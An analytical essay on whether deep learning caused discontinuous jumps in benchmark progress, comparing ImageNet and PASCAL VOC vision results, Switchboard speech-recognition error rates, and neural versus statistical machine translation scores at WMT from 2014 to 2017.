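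The error fell by 9.4 percentage points in 2012, almost twice as much as in any other year, but in relative terms 2012 was an ordinary year for the new method. The error fell by 36% that year, compared with an average of 35% a year from 2012 to 2015, and the relative fall in 2014 was larger. Later falls in points were bound to be smaller, because a field with an error of 11.7% cannot cut it by 9.4 points without becoming nearly perfect.

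Segmented regression leads to the same conclusion. On the logarithmic scale, a straight line fitted to the four scores from 2012 to 2015 and extended back to 2011 gives 26.5%, close to the actual 25.8%. If the break came just after the 2011 contest, there was a large change of slope and no jump. If it came at the 2012 contest, there was also a jump, from the 23.6% that the old trend predicted to about 17% on the new line. That jump equals about nine months of progress at the new pace. Yearly scores cannot show which date is right, but with either date, the change of slope accounted for most of the distance from the old trend by 2015.

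The 2013 contest gave the first evidence of the faster pace. The winner's error was 11.7%, compared with about 21.6% if the old trend had continued, or about 15% if 2012 had been a one-off jump. Nine of the 18 teams in the classification task beat AlexNet's 16.4%.

Some of the faster progress may have come from more people working on the problem. In 2013, 24 teams entered, more than in the previous three years combined, and 36 entered in 2014. With more entrants, the best score tends to improve even if the average team does not. But individual groups improved rapidly too. The Oxford group's error fell from 27.0% with Fisher vectors in 2012 to 15.2% in 2013 and 7.3% in 2014. *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014) attributes the 2014 result to much deeper networks, with 16 to 19 layers of weights, built from very small filters.

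AlexNet's design had room for much lower error. Chatfield and colleagues trained a similar network and got an error of 16.7%, compared with 18.2% for a single AlexNet. They thought the difference probably came from taking their crops from the whole picture, not just its centre. Another of their networks, with eight layers like AlexNet, reached 13.1%.

Data also partly explains the timing of the break. In the 2017 reprint of *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton call the large labelled dataset the "essential missing ingredient". The contest had offered such a dataset since 2010. If someone had entered a weaker convolutional network in 2011, the same progress might have looked more gradual.

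The 2012 result stands out slightly more in single-object localisation, a task added in 2011 that requires a system to name an object and draw a box around it. The lowest error fell from 42.5% in 2011 to 34.2% in 2012, 29.9% in 2013 and 25.3% in 2014, which are relative reductions of 20%, 13% and 15%. However, only two teams entered in 2011, and there were no earlier results from which to estimate a trend.

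### PASCAL VOC and object detection

PASCAL VOC has a slightly longer history. Chatfield and colleagues trace scores on the 2007 images from 54.5% in 2008, for a method that preceded Fisher vectors, to 61.7% for Fisher vectors in 2010, a gain of about 3.6 points a year. Continuing at that rate gives roughly 73% by late 2013, so the first network results in this series, 73.4% in late 2013, were almost exactly on the old trend. Networks then gained another nine points in less than a year, reaching 82.4% in 2014.

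This series is weaker evidence of smooth progress than it seems. It includes only a selection of methods and has no score between 2010 and 2013, so the field could have improved steadily in those years or stood still and then jumped. The later networks had also been trained on ImageNet pictures. The series does support the claim that progress was faster after the switch.

Detection is a harder task, in which a system has to find every object in a picture and draw a box around it. The best-known early success of learned methods in detection is R-CNN, from the University of California, Berkeley, which picks out regions that might contain an object and runs a convolutional network on each. ImageNet added a detection task in 2013, and the University of Amsterdam won it with a mean average precision of 22.6%. Its system was already partly learned, since it used engineered colour descriptors and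 then adjusted the scores with a convolutional network. R-CNN scored 31.4% on the same test, a relative improvement of 39%.

R-CNN had also trained on the pictures from the classification task. Russakovsky and colleagues found that training on such pictures added 1.3 points to one team's score and 3.4 to another's, so they probably explain less than half of R-CNN's 8.8-point lead. That lead can't be expressed in years of progress because there was no detection contest before 2013.

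The contest's winning detection score almost doubled in a year, from 22.6% to 43.9%, but intermediate results make the improvement look more gradual. R-CNN reached 31.4% with the 2013 training pictures and 34.5% with the larger 2014 set. A Singapore team that built on R-CNN got 37.2% without outside pictures, and Google's winning entry, which used them, got 43.9%. Russakovsky and colleagues estimate that the extra training data added only about one to four points at a time, and credit most of the improvement to better algorithms.

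## How far did speech recognition errors really fall on Switchboard in 2011?

In 2011, Microsoft reported that a deep network reduced word error rate on Switchboard from 27.4% to 18.5%. The comparison was with the group's own GMM-HMM, whereas AlexNet beat rival teams on a test with secret answers. Other laboratories had already built better speech recognizers by 2004.

### What the network replaced

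A GMM-HMM recognizer searches for the word sequence W that maximises

P(sound | W) × P(W)

The second factor comes from a language model, which in Microsoft's system used counts of three-word sequences. To compute the first, the recognizer splits each word into speech sounds and each sound into three HMM states. A "t" sounds different after an "s" than before an "r", so the recognizer keeps separate states for the same sound next to different neighbors, and merges similar states when it has few examples of them. Microsoft's system had 9,304 states, each with a mixture of 40 bell curves.

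The group's second paper of 2011, *Feature Engineering in Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks for Conversational Speech Transcription* (Seide, Li and colleagues), describes the replacement in detail. The network had seven hidden layers of 2,048 units, and its input included the five slices of sound on each side of the current one. Its output was the probability of each state given the sound, but the HMM needs the reverse, which Bayes' rule supplies:

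P(sound | state) = P(state | sound) × P(sound) / P(state)

P(state) is how often the state occurs in the training data. The system can ignore P(sound), because it is the same for every state and so doesn't affect which words the system chooses. The list of states, the language model and the 58,000-word vocabulary did not change.

### Stronger baselines, smaller gains

The headline error rates of 27.4% and 18.5% come from phone calls in the Fisher collection, although people refer to the benchmark as Switchboard. For Fisher, volunteers received a small payment to discuss a set topic with a stranger. These calls make up half of RT03S, a test that the US standards agency NIST assembled in spring 2003. The group developed its system on the Switchboard half of an older NIST test from 2000, Hub5'00. (Below, "Hub5'00" means only that half.) There the error fell from 23.6% to 16.1%.

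A reduction of a third was at the high end of the results. In a two-page summary of the work, Seide and colleagues also report that the network cut errors by 26% to 28% on the other half of RT03S, on voicemail and on recorded teleconferences.

Seide and colleagues used a GMM with two standard refinements as their baseline because they considered the refinements too well established to leave out. A GMM without them had an error rate of 28.7% on Hub5'00, compared with 17.0% for a network. Using that weaker baseline would have let the group report a larger gain, a relative reduction of 41%.

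That GMM still lacked speaker adaptation, another standard technique. A long vocal tract has lower resonances than a short one, so the adapted system tries 20 ways of stretching or squeezing the frequency scale and keeps the one that fits the caller best. It then uses its first transcript to estimate a further correction and transcribes the call again. These two steps cut the GMM's error rate from 23.6% to 21.5% and then 20.4%. To the group's surprise, the network's error rate fell only from 17.1% to 16.8% and then 16.4%, because its layers had already learned to ignore many of the differences between speakers. Adaptation closed about 40% of the gap between the two systems, roughly the share that tuning closed for Fisher vectors in vision.

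Besides using adaptation, the group's best GMM system was trained on 2,000 hours of speech instead of 309, and it transcribed each call in several passes and combined the results.

| GMM baseline | Test | GMM | Network | Relative error reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 309 hours, without standard refinements | Hub5'00 | 28.7% | 17.0% | 41% |
| 309 hours, with refinements | RT03S, Fisher half | 27.4% | 18.5% | 32% |
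| 309 hours, with refinements | Hub5'00 | 23.6% | 16.1% | 32% |
| 309 hours, both systems adapted to the speaker | Hub5'00 | 20.4% | 16.4% | 20% |
| 2,000 hours, adapted, several passes | Hub5'00 | 17.1% | 16.1% | 6% |
| 2,000 hours, adapted, several passes | RT03S, Fisher half | 18.6% | 18.5% | 1% |

The network's scores vary a little because the group kept refining it. The final version, with adaptation, reached an error rate of 15.5% on Hub5'00 and 16.9% on the Fisher half of RT03S. These rates are 24% lower than those of the adapted GMM with the same training data, and 9% lower than those of the best GMM system on both tests. I think 20% to 24% is the fairest estimate of the network's own contribution, since it comes from comparing two systems with the same recordings and the same kinds of help.

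The result in the last row of the table is more impressive than it looks, because the network matched the best GMM system with less than a sixth of the recorded speech, in a single pass and without adapting to individual speakers. Both systems' language models had learned from the transcripts of the 2,000 hours, so the network needed fewer recordings but not less text. Hinton and colleagues likewise concluded that deep networks need less data than GMMs for the same accuracy. The networks' main drawback was slow training, because the work was hard to divide among many machines. Training Microsoft's network on 309 hours of speech took about 30 days, even on graphics processors. At that speed, 2,000 hours would have taken more than six months.

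### Where the gain came from

The second 2011 paper also breaks the improvement into steps.

| System | Hub5'00 | RT03S, Fisher half |
|---|---|---|
| GMM baseline | 23.6% | 27.4% |
| Network with one hidden layer, one slice of sound | 26.0% | 29.4% |
| Ten neighbouring slices added | 22.4% | 25.7% |
| Seven hidden layers instead of one | 17.1% | 19.6% |
| Training targets realigned using the network | 16.4% | 18.6% |
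| Smallest weights removed | 16.1% | 18.5% |

A network with one hidden layer and one slice of sound did worse than the GMM. With the neighbouring slices it was only 6% better on the Fisher half. Adding layers gave the largest improvement, 6.1 of the 10.9 points between the first network and the last. The group kept the number of weights almost constant when it went from one layer to seven, so this improvement didn't come from making the network bigger. A single layer of 16,000 units, more than three times as wide as the one in the table, still had an error of 22.1% on Hub5'00.

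Realignment helped because the training targets had come from a GMM-HMM, which sometimes assigned a slice of sound to the wrong state. Once the network was better than the GMM, it could produce better targets for its own further training.

The table does not show how much networks gained from predicting context-dependent states, because every network in it already predicts all 9,304. Earlier hybrids had predicted which speech sound was present, regardless of its neighbours, and researchers had long assumed that a network could not handle thousands of context-dependent states. Experiments on Bing voice search had found the change crucial.

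The group also tested pretraining, which sets up the layers one at a time before the main training begins and which many people then thought essential. Without it, networks with two or three hidden layers were nearly two points worse, but the seven-layer network was only 0.3 points worse. The 2011 result therefore owed little to the training method that had revived interest in deep networks. Anyone with the computing power and willingness to train seven layers could have had most of the gain without it.

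### Better recognizers from 2004

IBM had a more accurate system in 2004 than Microsoft's best GMM system. From 2002 to 2004, several laboratories competed to transcribe telephone calls in EARS, a programme funded by the US defence research agency DARPA. *Advances in Speech Transcription at IBM under the DARPA EARS Program* (Chen, Kingsbury and colleagues, 2006) reports an error of 16.1% on the 2003 test for IBM's 2004 system, compared with 20.4% for the winner of the 2003 evaluation. Those figures cover the whole test. Its two halves are about the same size, so averaging Microsoft's scores on them gives comparable figures of about 22% for its best GMM system and 23% for the 2011 network. IBM's engineered system therefore made 30% fewer errors than the network, seven years earlier.

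IBM lowered its error rate through a series of improvements. It used roughly ten times as much training speech as before. Taking account of three neighbouring sounds on each side instead of two cut the error rate by 1.6 points, and a new way of training the features cut it by about 1.4. A larger language model and a better way of choosing among candidate transcripts lowered it from 17.4% to 16.1%.

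Some of the difference between IBM and Microsoft comes from data and computing time, but a BBN system allows a comparison with similar amounts of speech. Prasad, Matsoukas and colleagues (2005), in *The 2004 BBN/LIMSI 20xRT English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System*, tested an adapted GMM trained on 370 hours. Its error rate was 19.0% on the Fisher half of the 2003 test, which Microsoft used for its headline result. Microsoft's adapted network scored 16.9%, which is 11% lower. Unlike Microsoft's GMM baseline, the BBN model had not yet had discriminative training, which trains the GMM to separate right words from likely wrong ones. On another test, this training lowered a larger BBN model's error rate by as much as 2.7 points. A gain of two points here would have put the 2004 GMM level with the 2011 network. The systems differed in other ways, including their language models,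 so this can't establish that the network had no advantage. But Microsoft's 27.4% baseline was clearly far above the lowest error rate GMMs could reach with a few hundred hours of speech.

These older systems also used some learned components. *Recent Innovations in Speech-to-Text Transcription at SRI-ICSI-UW* (Stolcke, Chen and colleagues, 2006) lists features estimated by small neural networks among the recognizer's inputs. BBN's partner, the French laboratory LIMSI, used a neural language model that lowered the error rate by 0.3 to 0.5 points. IBM's new features came from a transformation fitted to training data, and Chen and colleagues themselves compared it with neural methods.

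### The record since 1995

Saon, Kuo and colleagues (2015), in *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System*, summarize the benchmark's history with four error rates: 43% in 1995, 19.3% in 2000, 15.2% in 2004 and 8.0% in 2015. Taken at face value, these figures imply that the error fell by about 6% a year both from 2000 to 2004 and from 2004 to 2015, and that the switch to deep networks did not change the pace.

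However, the four numbers come from at least three tests. The 1995 figure is older than Hub5'00, the 2000 evaluation. The 19.3% comes from Hub5'00, presumably its Switchboard half, and so does the 8.0%. Chen and colleagues make clear that the 15.2% is IBM's result on RT04, the 2004 evaluation test, which is much harder than Hub5'00. *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (Saon, Kurata and colleagues, 2017) reports that a single IBM system had an error rate of 5.5% on Hub5'00 and 7.7% on RT04. Switching to the harder test makes progress before 2004 look slower than it was, and switching back makes progress after 2004 look faster.

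The next table separates these mixed comparisons from comparisons on a single test. The yearly fall is the constant percentage drop per year that would produce the total change.

| Period | Error | Test | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995–2000 | 43% to 19.3% | Mixed | 15% |
| 2000–2004 | 19.3% to 15.2% | Mixed | 6% |
| 2004–2015 | 15.2% to 8.0% | Mixed | 6% |
| 2003–2004 | 20.4% to 16.1% | 2003 test | 21% |
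| 2004–2017 | 16.1% to 8.0% | 2003 test | 5% |
| 2004–2017 | 15.2% to 7.7% | RT04 | 5% |
| 2011–2014 | 15.5% to 10.4% | Hub5'00 | 12% |
| 2014–2017 | 10.4% to 5.5% | Hub5'00 | 19% |
| 2017–2022 | 5.5% to 4.3% | Hub5'00 | 5% |

The error rate of leading neural network systems fell by about 16% a year from 2011 to 2017, measured from Microsoft's adapted network in 2011 to IBM's best systems in later years. But the lowest error rate on the 2003 test only halved between 2004 and 2017, a fall of 5% a year. Both can be true only if the lowest error rate barely fell for much of the period after 2004.

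A rough calculation suggests that the record began to fall again between 2011 and 2014, when networks probably took it. Microsoft's two GMM systems had error rates 22% to 27% lower on Hub5'00 than on the whole 2003 test. If the same proportion held for IBM's 2004 system, it would have scored about 12% on Hub5'00. Microsoft's network was still well above that in 2011, at 15.5%, but IBM had reached 10.4% by 2014. Quite possibly nobody noticed the change, because laboratories had stopped reporting results on the 2003 and 2004 tests.

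I therefore think the 2011 result was the start of a change in the rate of progress, not a jump. It did not beat the best prior system, so it equals zero years of prior progress. It looks like a jump only if we treat Microsoft's own GMM as the state of the art. In that case, the 32% reduction equals 6.6 years of progress at the 2000–2004 pace of 6% a year, and the fairer figure of 20% equals 3.7 years. That pace is probably too low, for the reason given above, which would make both estimates too high.

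With deep networks, the error rate also did not fall clearly faster than in earlier periods of progress. The pace was close to that of 1995 to 2000, though that comparison mixes two tests, and slower than from 2003 to 2004, when IBM and its rivals received a great deal of new data. If the error on RT04 had kept falling by 6% a year after 2004, it would have reached 7.0% in 2017, slightly better than the 7.7% that IBM achieved with networks. Deep networks ended a stall. The end of DARPA's programme may have contributed to the stall, since laboratories lost both a contest and a supply of new recordings, but GMMs may also have been nearing their limits. Saon and colleagues describe 2004 as the height of GMM technology.

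The fast progress after 2011 came mostly from better methods. The 2014 system with 10.4% error was trained on 262 hours of speech, slightly less than Microsoft's network. IBM then trained on about 2,000 hours and combined different kinds of network, which cut the error to 9.3%. Better language models, some of them neural, lowered it to 8.0%. The system still used an HMM, and a GMM still produced the alignments for training. Learned methods replaced parts of the recognizer one at a time, which is one reason the error fell in several steps.

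Neural networks also made good results much easier to get. By 2015, several laboratories had error rates of 12% to 14% on Hub5'00 with fairly simple systems. That is about the same as my estimate for IBM's elaborate 2004 system, so the typical laboratory's results improved much more than the record did.

### Familiar voices

After the first paper appeared, Microsoft's researchers learned that 36 of the 40 speakers in Hub5'00 also appear in the Switchboard training data, in different calls. A system can do well on the test partly because it has learned those voices. This overlap doesn't explain the 2011 gain, because the Fisher half of RT03S shares no speakers with the training data and the reduction there was just as large.

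The overlap between training and test speakers matters more for the later records. Saon and colleagues found that some of the test speakers appear in up to eight training conversations, and they considered the 5.5% error rate of 2017 too optimistic. IBM's average across all its test sets was around 8%, which they called more realistic. On CallHome, the other half of Hub5'00, in which people talk to friends and relatives, the system's error rate was 10.3%.

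### How well do people do?

For years, researchers cited 4% as the human error rate on Switchboard. Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, traced that number to a "personal communication" and could find no study behind it. To get a better one, they slipped the Hub5'00 recordings into the work Microsoft sent to a transcription company every week. One person transcribed each recording and a second corrected the result. Their error rate was 5.9% on the Switchboard half and 11.3% on CallHome. Microsoft's system scored 5.8% and 11.0%, a margin of about 20 words out of 21,400 on the Switchboard half, and the company announced human parity.

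IBM repeated the measurement with more effort. Three transcribers who knew the scoring conventions listened to each recording several times, and a fourth checked their work. The best of the three had an error rate of 5.1% on the Switchboard half and 6.8% on CallHome. IBM's system had error rates of 5.5% and 10.3%, lower than Microsoft's, but Saon and colleagues concluded that it had not reached human level on either half and was far from it on CallHome.

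Xiong and colleagues replied that there is no single human error rate. Microsoft's transcribers heard the same short segments as the machine and transcribed each one independently, while IBM's could listen to one side of a whole conversation and get used to the speaker. An earlier study of the 2003 test found that transcripts made with extreme care differed by 4.1% to 4.5%, and quick ones by 9.6%. Microsoft's claim is reasonable if parity means matching ordinary commercial work, but not if it means matching a careful expert, at least for the systems of 2017.

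Part of the remaining error came from mistakes in the official transcripts. Faria, Janin and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark*, hired a linguist to correct those for the Switchboard half. Many of the mistakes came from a program that had expanded every contraction, changing "I'm" to "I am" whatever the speaker had said. With the corrected transcripts and some changes to the scoring rules, the error of IBM's best system fell from the published 4.3% to 2.3%. Faria and colleagues also bought human transcripts from three companies. The two that labelled the speakers, from TranscribeMe and Rev.com, had errors of 4.3% and 4.8%. A first-draft grade from TranscribeMe and a transcript from cielo24 had errors of 13% and 12%. These did not label the speakers, so the researchers scored them against a reference that merged both sides of each call,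 which may have added some errors. The linguist could consult the human services' transcripts but none of the machines', so any bias should have favoured the people. Machines had passed ordinary professional transcribers on this test by 2022, though still with the help of familiar voices.

Correcting the transcripts alone lowered the error rate of each of the six systems that Faria and colleagues tested by 1.7 to 2.4 points, regardless of how accurate the system was. Subtracting two points from both of Microsoft's 2011 scores on Hub5'00 changes the reduction in errors only from 32% to 35%. Subtracting two points from the 2017 and 2022 scores has a larger effect, because the error rate then falls from 3.5% to 2.3%, or 8% a year instead of 5%. Errors in the test transcripts therefore explain some of the apparent slowdown after 2017.

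## Did neural translation leap past phrase-based translation between 2014 and 2016?

Speech researchers put a neural network inside an existing recognizer and kept most of its other parts. Translation researchers began the same way, but by 2016 the leading systems had dropped the older components. In 2014 neural translation could beat an ordinary phrase-based system but not the best one. In 2015 it tied for first place at WMT in one direction, English to German, and in 2016 Edinburgh's networks came first or joint first in most of the directions they entered. Whether this was a jump depends mainly on which older systems are used to define the trend. Phrase-based translation had almost stopped improving by then, but a related statistical method was still improving.

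### Phrases, trees and networks

A phrase-based system gives every candidate translation d a score and searches for the candidate with the highest one:

score(d) = λ₁h₁(d) + λ₂h₂(d) + …

Each h is a feature, a number that someone chose for the system to compute, and each λ is a weight that the developers tune on translated text. One feature measures how often the training text pairs the phrases, another measures how normal the output looks in the target language, and another measures how far the phrases have moved. Edinburgh's phrase-based systems for the 2016 contest generally had 500 to 1,000 features (Williams, Sennrich and colleagues, 2016, *Edinburgh’s Statistical Machine Translation Systems for WMT16*). Sennrich (2018), in *Neural Machine Translation*, names "feature engineering" as the main research trend in statistical translation.

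Phrase pairs work poorly for German, which often puts the verb at the end of a clause. Syntax-based systems, also statistical, use grammar rules extracted from parsed sentences. One rule in Koehn (2015), in *Machine Translation*, turns "aushändigen" at the end of a German verb phrase into "passing on" at the start of an English one, with open slots for the two phrases in between. The rules come from data, but people choose the parser, the grammar labels and the features, so syntax-based translation is an engineered method too.

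A neural system has no list of features. It computes the probability of a translation T of the source sentence S one word at a time:

p(T | S) = p(y₁ | S) × p(y₂ | y₁, S) × p(y₃ | y₁, y₂, S) × …

where y₁, y₂ and so on are the words of the translation. The first such systems squeezed the whole source sentence into one list of numbers, and quality fell on long sentences, as Sennrich (2016), in *Neural Machine Translation*, explains. Attention removes this bottleneck. The encoder keeps a separate list h_j for each source word, and before the decoder produces word i, it computes a weighted average of them:

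c_i = Σ α_ij h_j

The weights α_ij add up to 1. A small network computes them by comparing each h_j with the decoder's current state. This network is trained with the rest of the model, so nobody has to specify which source words matter for which target words.

### Neural parts inside statistical systems

Philipp Koehn, who helped to develop phrase-based translation, distinguished two strategies in that 2015 talk: an incremental one, which replaced statistical components with neural ones, and a "leap forward", which started from scratch. The incremental strategy came first. Koehn credits it to Holger Schwenk, who used a neural language model in a statistical translation system in 2006. Such a model represents each word as a list of numbers, with similar lists for words that occur in similar contexts. Unlike a model built from counts, it can therefore apply what it has learned about "coffee"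 to "tea".

In 2014 Jacob Devlin and colleagues at BBN extended the idea with a joint model, which predicts each target word from the preceding target words and a window of source words. On Arabic-to-English translation, the model added 3.0 BLEU points to a strong system that already had a neural language model, and 6.3 points to a simpler one.

Gains at Edinburgh were smaller. Koehn reports that a neural language model raised a syntax-based English-German system from 20.0 to 20.6, and that adding a second network, which predicts words from their position in the grammatical tree, raised it to 21.0. At the 2015 contest, the syntax-based system scored 24.0 with its neural parts and 22.6 without them, though Koehn cautions that the two versions also differed in other ways. In a phrase-based system for English to Romanian, Williams and colleagues found that removing the neural language model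 lowered the score by only 0.2 points. Other laboratories used networks to rerank the candidates produced by a statistical system, as Peter, Toutounchi and colleagues (2015) did at RWTH Aachen. By 2015, some of the statistical systems that neural translation had to beat already contained neural networks.

### The first fully neural systems

In 2014 Ilya Sutskever, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le at Google tested a purely neural system on that year's WMT task for English to French. Five networks with their predictions averaged scored 34.8, compared with 33.3 for a phrase-based baseline. But the best published system had scored 37.0, so the result counts as zero years of prior progress, as Microsoft's speech result did. Using the networks to rerank the baseline's 1,000 best candidates for each sentence gave a higher score, 36.5.

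Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio in Montréal introduced attention the same year. On the same test, it raised a single network's score from 17.8 to 26.8, and longer training brought that to 28.5. This was well below the phrase-based baseline's 33.3, largely because the network's vocabulary was limited to 30,000 words in each language. On sentences without unknown words, the network scored 36.2, slightly above the baseline's 35.6.

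Neural translation first clearly beat competing teams in 2015 at IWSLT, a yearly workshop on translating speech, in a task that involved translating TED talks from English to German. A neural system built by Luong and Manning at Stanford scored 30.85, and the next best system scored 26.18, according to *Neural Machine Translation* (Luong, Cho and Manning, 2016).

WMT's 2015 results were more mixed. *Montreal Neural Machine Translation Systems for WMT'15* (Jean, Firat and colleagues, 2015) describes entries in five translation directions, each an ensemble that averages the predictions of several networks. The table compares their scores with those of the best statistical systems, which Koehn lists.

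| Direction | Montréal ensemble | Best statistical system | Montréal's rank with human judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 24.8 | 24.0 | Joint 1st of 16 |
| English to Czech | 18.3 | 18.2 | 4th of 8 |
| German to English | 27.6 | 29.3 | 6th or 7th of 13 |
| Czech to English | 23.3 | 26.2 | 3rd or 4th of 7 |
| Finnish to English | 13.6 | 19.7 | 10th of 14 |

The English-German system shared first place with Edinburgh's syntax-based one. Montréal had built it before its other systems, using only the previous year's training data, and had enlarged its vocabulary to 500,000 words. The Finnish system had the least translated text to learn from, about two million sentence pairs, and *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (Koehn and Knowles, 2017) lists the amount of training data among the method's main difficulties. Experts could reasonably disagree about where neural translation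 was going. Koehn called deep learning "a disruption" in his talk, but he headed the slide with Montréal's scores "Does Any of This Work?"

### One test set from 2013 to 2017

Scores from different contests are hard to compare because some tests are easier than others. Edinburgh's researchers avoided this problem by scoring each year's English-German system on the same sentences, the 2013 WMT test. Sennrich, who led the work on Edinburgh's neural systems, collected the scores. The neural score for 2015 comes from Montréal.

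| BLEU on the 2013 test | 2013 | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase-based | 20.3 | 20.9 | 20.8 | 21.5 | |
| Syntax-based | 19.4 | 20.2 | 22.0 | 22.1 | |
| Neural | | | 18.9 | 24.7 | 26.0 |

The size of the 2016 jump depends heavily on which row is used for the earlier trend. The best statistical system was phrase-based in 2013 and syntax-based in 2015, and the top statistical score rose by 0.85 points a year between them. The neural score of 24.7 in 2016 was 2.7 points above the 2015 record. At the earlier rate, that gain would have taken 3.2 years. It took one, which put the neural system 2.2 years ahead of the trend.

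| Earlier trend | 2013 | 2015 | Points per year | Gain to 24.7 | Years of prior progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best statistical system | 20.3 | 22.0 | 0.85 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| Syntax-based only | 19.4 | 22.0 | 1.30 | 2.7 | 1.1 |
| Phrase-based only | 20.3 | 20.8 | 0.25 | 3.9 | 14.6 |

The figure of about 15 years is a poor measure, though it would count as a substantial jump by AI Impacts' standard. Phrase-based translation was not the best prior method for this language pair, and its measured progress was so slow that small differences in score change the figure a lot. If the phrase-based system had scored 20.5 in 2015 instead of 20.8, the figure would be 41 years, and with 21.1 it would be eight. Changing the best statistical score by the same 0.3 points only moves the figure in the first row between 1.4 and 3.3 years.

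The two-year figure has its own weakness, because the syntax-based system owed part of its rise to neural components. These added about one point on this test, according to Koehn's figures. Without them, the best statistical score in 2015 would have been about 21.0, the old rate of improvement would have been 0.35 points a year, and the jump would have equaled nearly ten years of progress. A forecast that extended the record scores by a year would have been off by about two years of progress, but the estimate of how long hand-designed features alone would have taken to reach 24.7 is much longer and much less certain.

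A longer record also makes the phrase-based plateau look unusual. Sennrich (2016) cited a comparison on the 2007 English-German test in a talk also called *Neural Machine Translation*, given two months before the one with the 2013 test scores. The best 2007 system scored 14.6 and a 2014 system scored 23.6, a gain of 1.3 points a year. At that rate, the 2016 result would be only about one year ahead. But points on different tests aren't equivalent, and two systems are weak evidence of a trend.

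The neural row is misleading too. It shows neural translation gaining 5.8 points between 2015 and 2016, from well below the older methods to well above them. But the row's 2015 score, 18.9, is 3.1 points below the syntax-based system's. On the 2015 test, Montréal's contest entry, an ensemble that tied for first place, beat the syntax-based system by 0.8 points, and a single Montréal network scored 1.6 points below that system. The 18.9 therefore probably belongs to a single network or an earlier version, not to the ensemble.

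If the ensemble had kept its lead on the 2013 test, it would have scored about 22.8. The best scores from 2013 to 2017 would then be 20.3, 20.9, 22.8, 24.7 and 26.0, with yearly gains of 0.6, 1.9, 1.9 and 1.3. Progress would have sped up in 2015, with no separate jump in 2016. But the 22.8 estimate could be a point too high, because Edinburgh's 2016 neural system led its syntax-based one by only 2.6 points on the 2013 test, compared with 3.6 on the 2015 test. In that case, the syntax-based system held the record in 2015, and the yearly gains were 0.6, 1.1, 2.7 and 1.3, with a modest jump in 2016.

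Edinburgh also used some of the older tests, including the 2013 one, to decide when to stop training its networks. This could have raised the 24.7 slightly, but it can't explain the lead, since the neural system was also 3.6 points ahead on the new 2016 test.

Neural scores kept rising quickly afterwards. On the 2015 test, the best neural score went from 24.8 in 2015 to 28.1 in 2016. Stahlberg, de Gispert and Byrne (2018), in *The University of Cambridge's Machine Translation Systems for WMT18*, reached 32.6, a gain of more than two points a year since 2016. Part of that gain came from more training text and part from the Transformer, a newer kind of network built around attention, which beat the older kind by about three points when each was used alone. Edinburgh's syntax-based system, by contrast, gained half a point on this test between 2015 and 2016.

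Stahlberg and colleagues also note that their phrase-based system often scored more than ten points below their best single network. But the phrase-based system was a plain one, and on the 2016 test it scored 2.8 points lower than Edinburgh's phrase-based system had two years earlier. Adding it to their combination of networks still raised the English-German score from 31.4 to 31.7.

### What raised the neural score within a year

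Edinburgh's 2016 system used the same basic design as Montréal's. Most of the improvement came from a few additions, and the team measured how much each one helped.

The first was a better way to handle rare words. Neural systems chose each output word from a fixed list, which is a serious limit in German, where writers freely join words together. In Sennrich's example, a network with a small vocabulary translated "indoor temperature" with only a marker for an unknown word, and one with a very large vocabulary produced "Innenpool". Edinburgh's network built "Innentemperatur" from two pieces. A program finds such pieces by splitting the training text into characters, then joining the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new symbol, tens of thousands of times over. This leaves common words whole and rare words in pieces. In Sennrich's comparison, the method raised the score from 22.0 to 22.8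 for English to German and from 19.1 to 20.4 for English to Russian. Statistical systems still scored higher on both, at about 24.

Back-translation helped much more. Far more German text exists without an English translation than with one. Statistical systems had always used untranslated text in their language models, but neural systems had mostly ignored it. The Edinburgh team translated German news sentences into English with a neural system, then trained the English-German network on the resulting pairs. The English in these pairs contains mistakes, but the network learns to produce the German, which is genuine. The team added 3.6 million such pairs to 4.2 million real ones.

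The next table combines the team's step-by-step results on the 2016 test (Sennrich and colleagues) with the scores of Edinburgh's statistical systems (Williams and colleagues).

| System, English to German | BLEU on the 2016 test |
|---|---|
| One network with subword pieces, translated text only | 26.8 |
| Phrase-based | 28.4 |
| Syntax-based | 30.6 |
| One network, back-translated text added | 31.6 |
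| Average of four saved versions of the network | 33.1 |
| Reranking by networks that write from right to left | 34.2 |

If it had been trained on translated text alone, the network would have lost to both statistical systems. Back-translation added 4.8 points, averaging 1.5 and reranking 1.1. The averaging was a kind of ensemble that needed little extra training, since the four versions came from a single training run. Reranking helped because the main network sometimes produced words that fitted its own output but not the source sentence, and a network that starts from the end of the sentence tends to make different mistakes.

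As with AlexNet, several smaller improvements looked like a single large one. The largest partly corrected an unfair comparison, because it let the neural system use monolingual text, which its rivals already used. An earlier experiment on English to German shows the same pattern. An ensemble of four networks scored 23.6 without back-translated text, below a syntax-based system's 24.4, and 26.5 with it.

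The 2017 gain had similar sources. Sennrich lists deeper networks, a technique that stabilises training, better settings, better ensembles and slightly more data.

### What people thought of the translations

The improvement was also large when measured by professional translators' corrections instead of automatic scores, which could have exaggerated it. After the 2015 IWSLT contest, translators corrected the output of five English-German systems on 600 segments, about 10,000 words, according to *IWSLT 2015* (2015), a page by the Italian research institute FBK. The organisers counted the edits, and Luong and colleagues report 16.2 per 100 words for the neural system and 21.8 for the next best, a reduction of 26%.

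Bentivogli, Bisazza and colleagues (2016), in *Neural versus Phrase-Based Machine Translation Quality*, compared the neural system with a phrase-based one in more detail. Sennrich's summary gives the edits with and without word endings, and the difference between the two measures errors of inflection. (The totals are higher than the contest's, so the scoring must have differed.)

| Edits per 100 words | Phrase-based | Neural | Reduction |
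|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, missing or added words, ignoring endings | 23.2 | 18.7 | 19% |
| Wrong endings | 5.1 | 3.0 | 41% |
| Words in the wrong place | 3.5 | 1.5 | 57% |

The network's lead was largest in grammar and word order, which phrase-based systems handle badly because they process only a few words at a time. Its lead was smaller in word choice, although wrong words made up most of both systems' errors.

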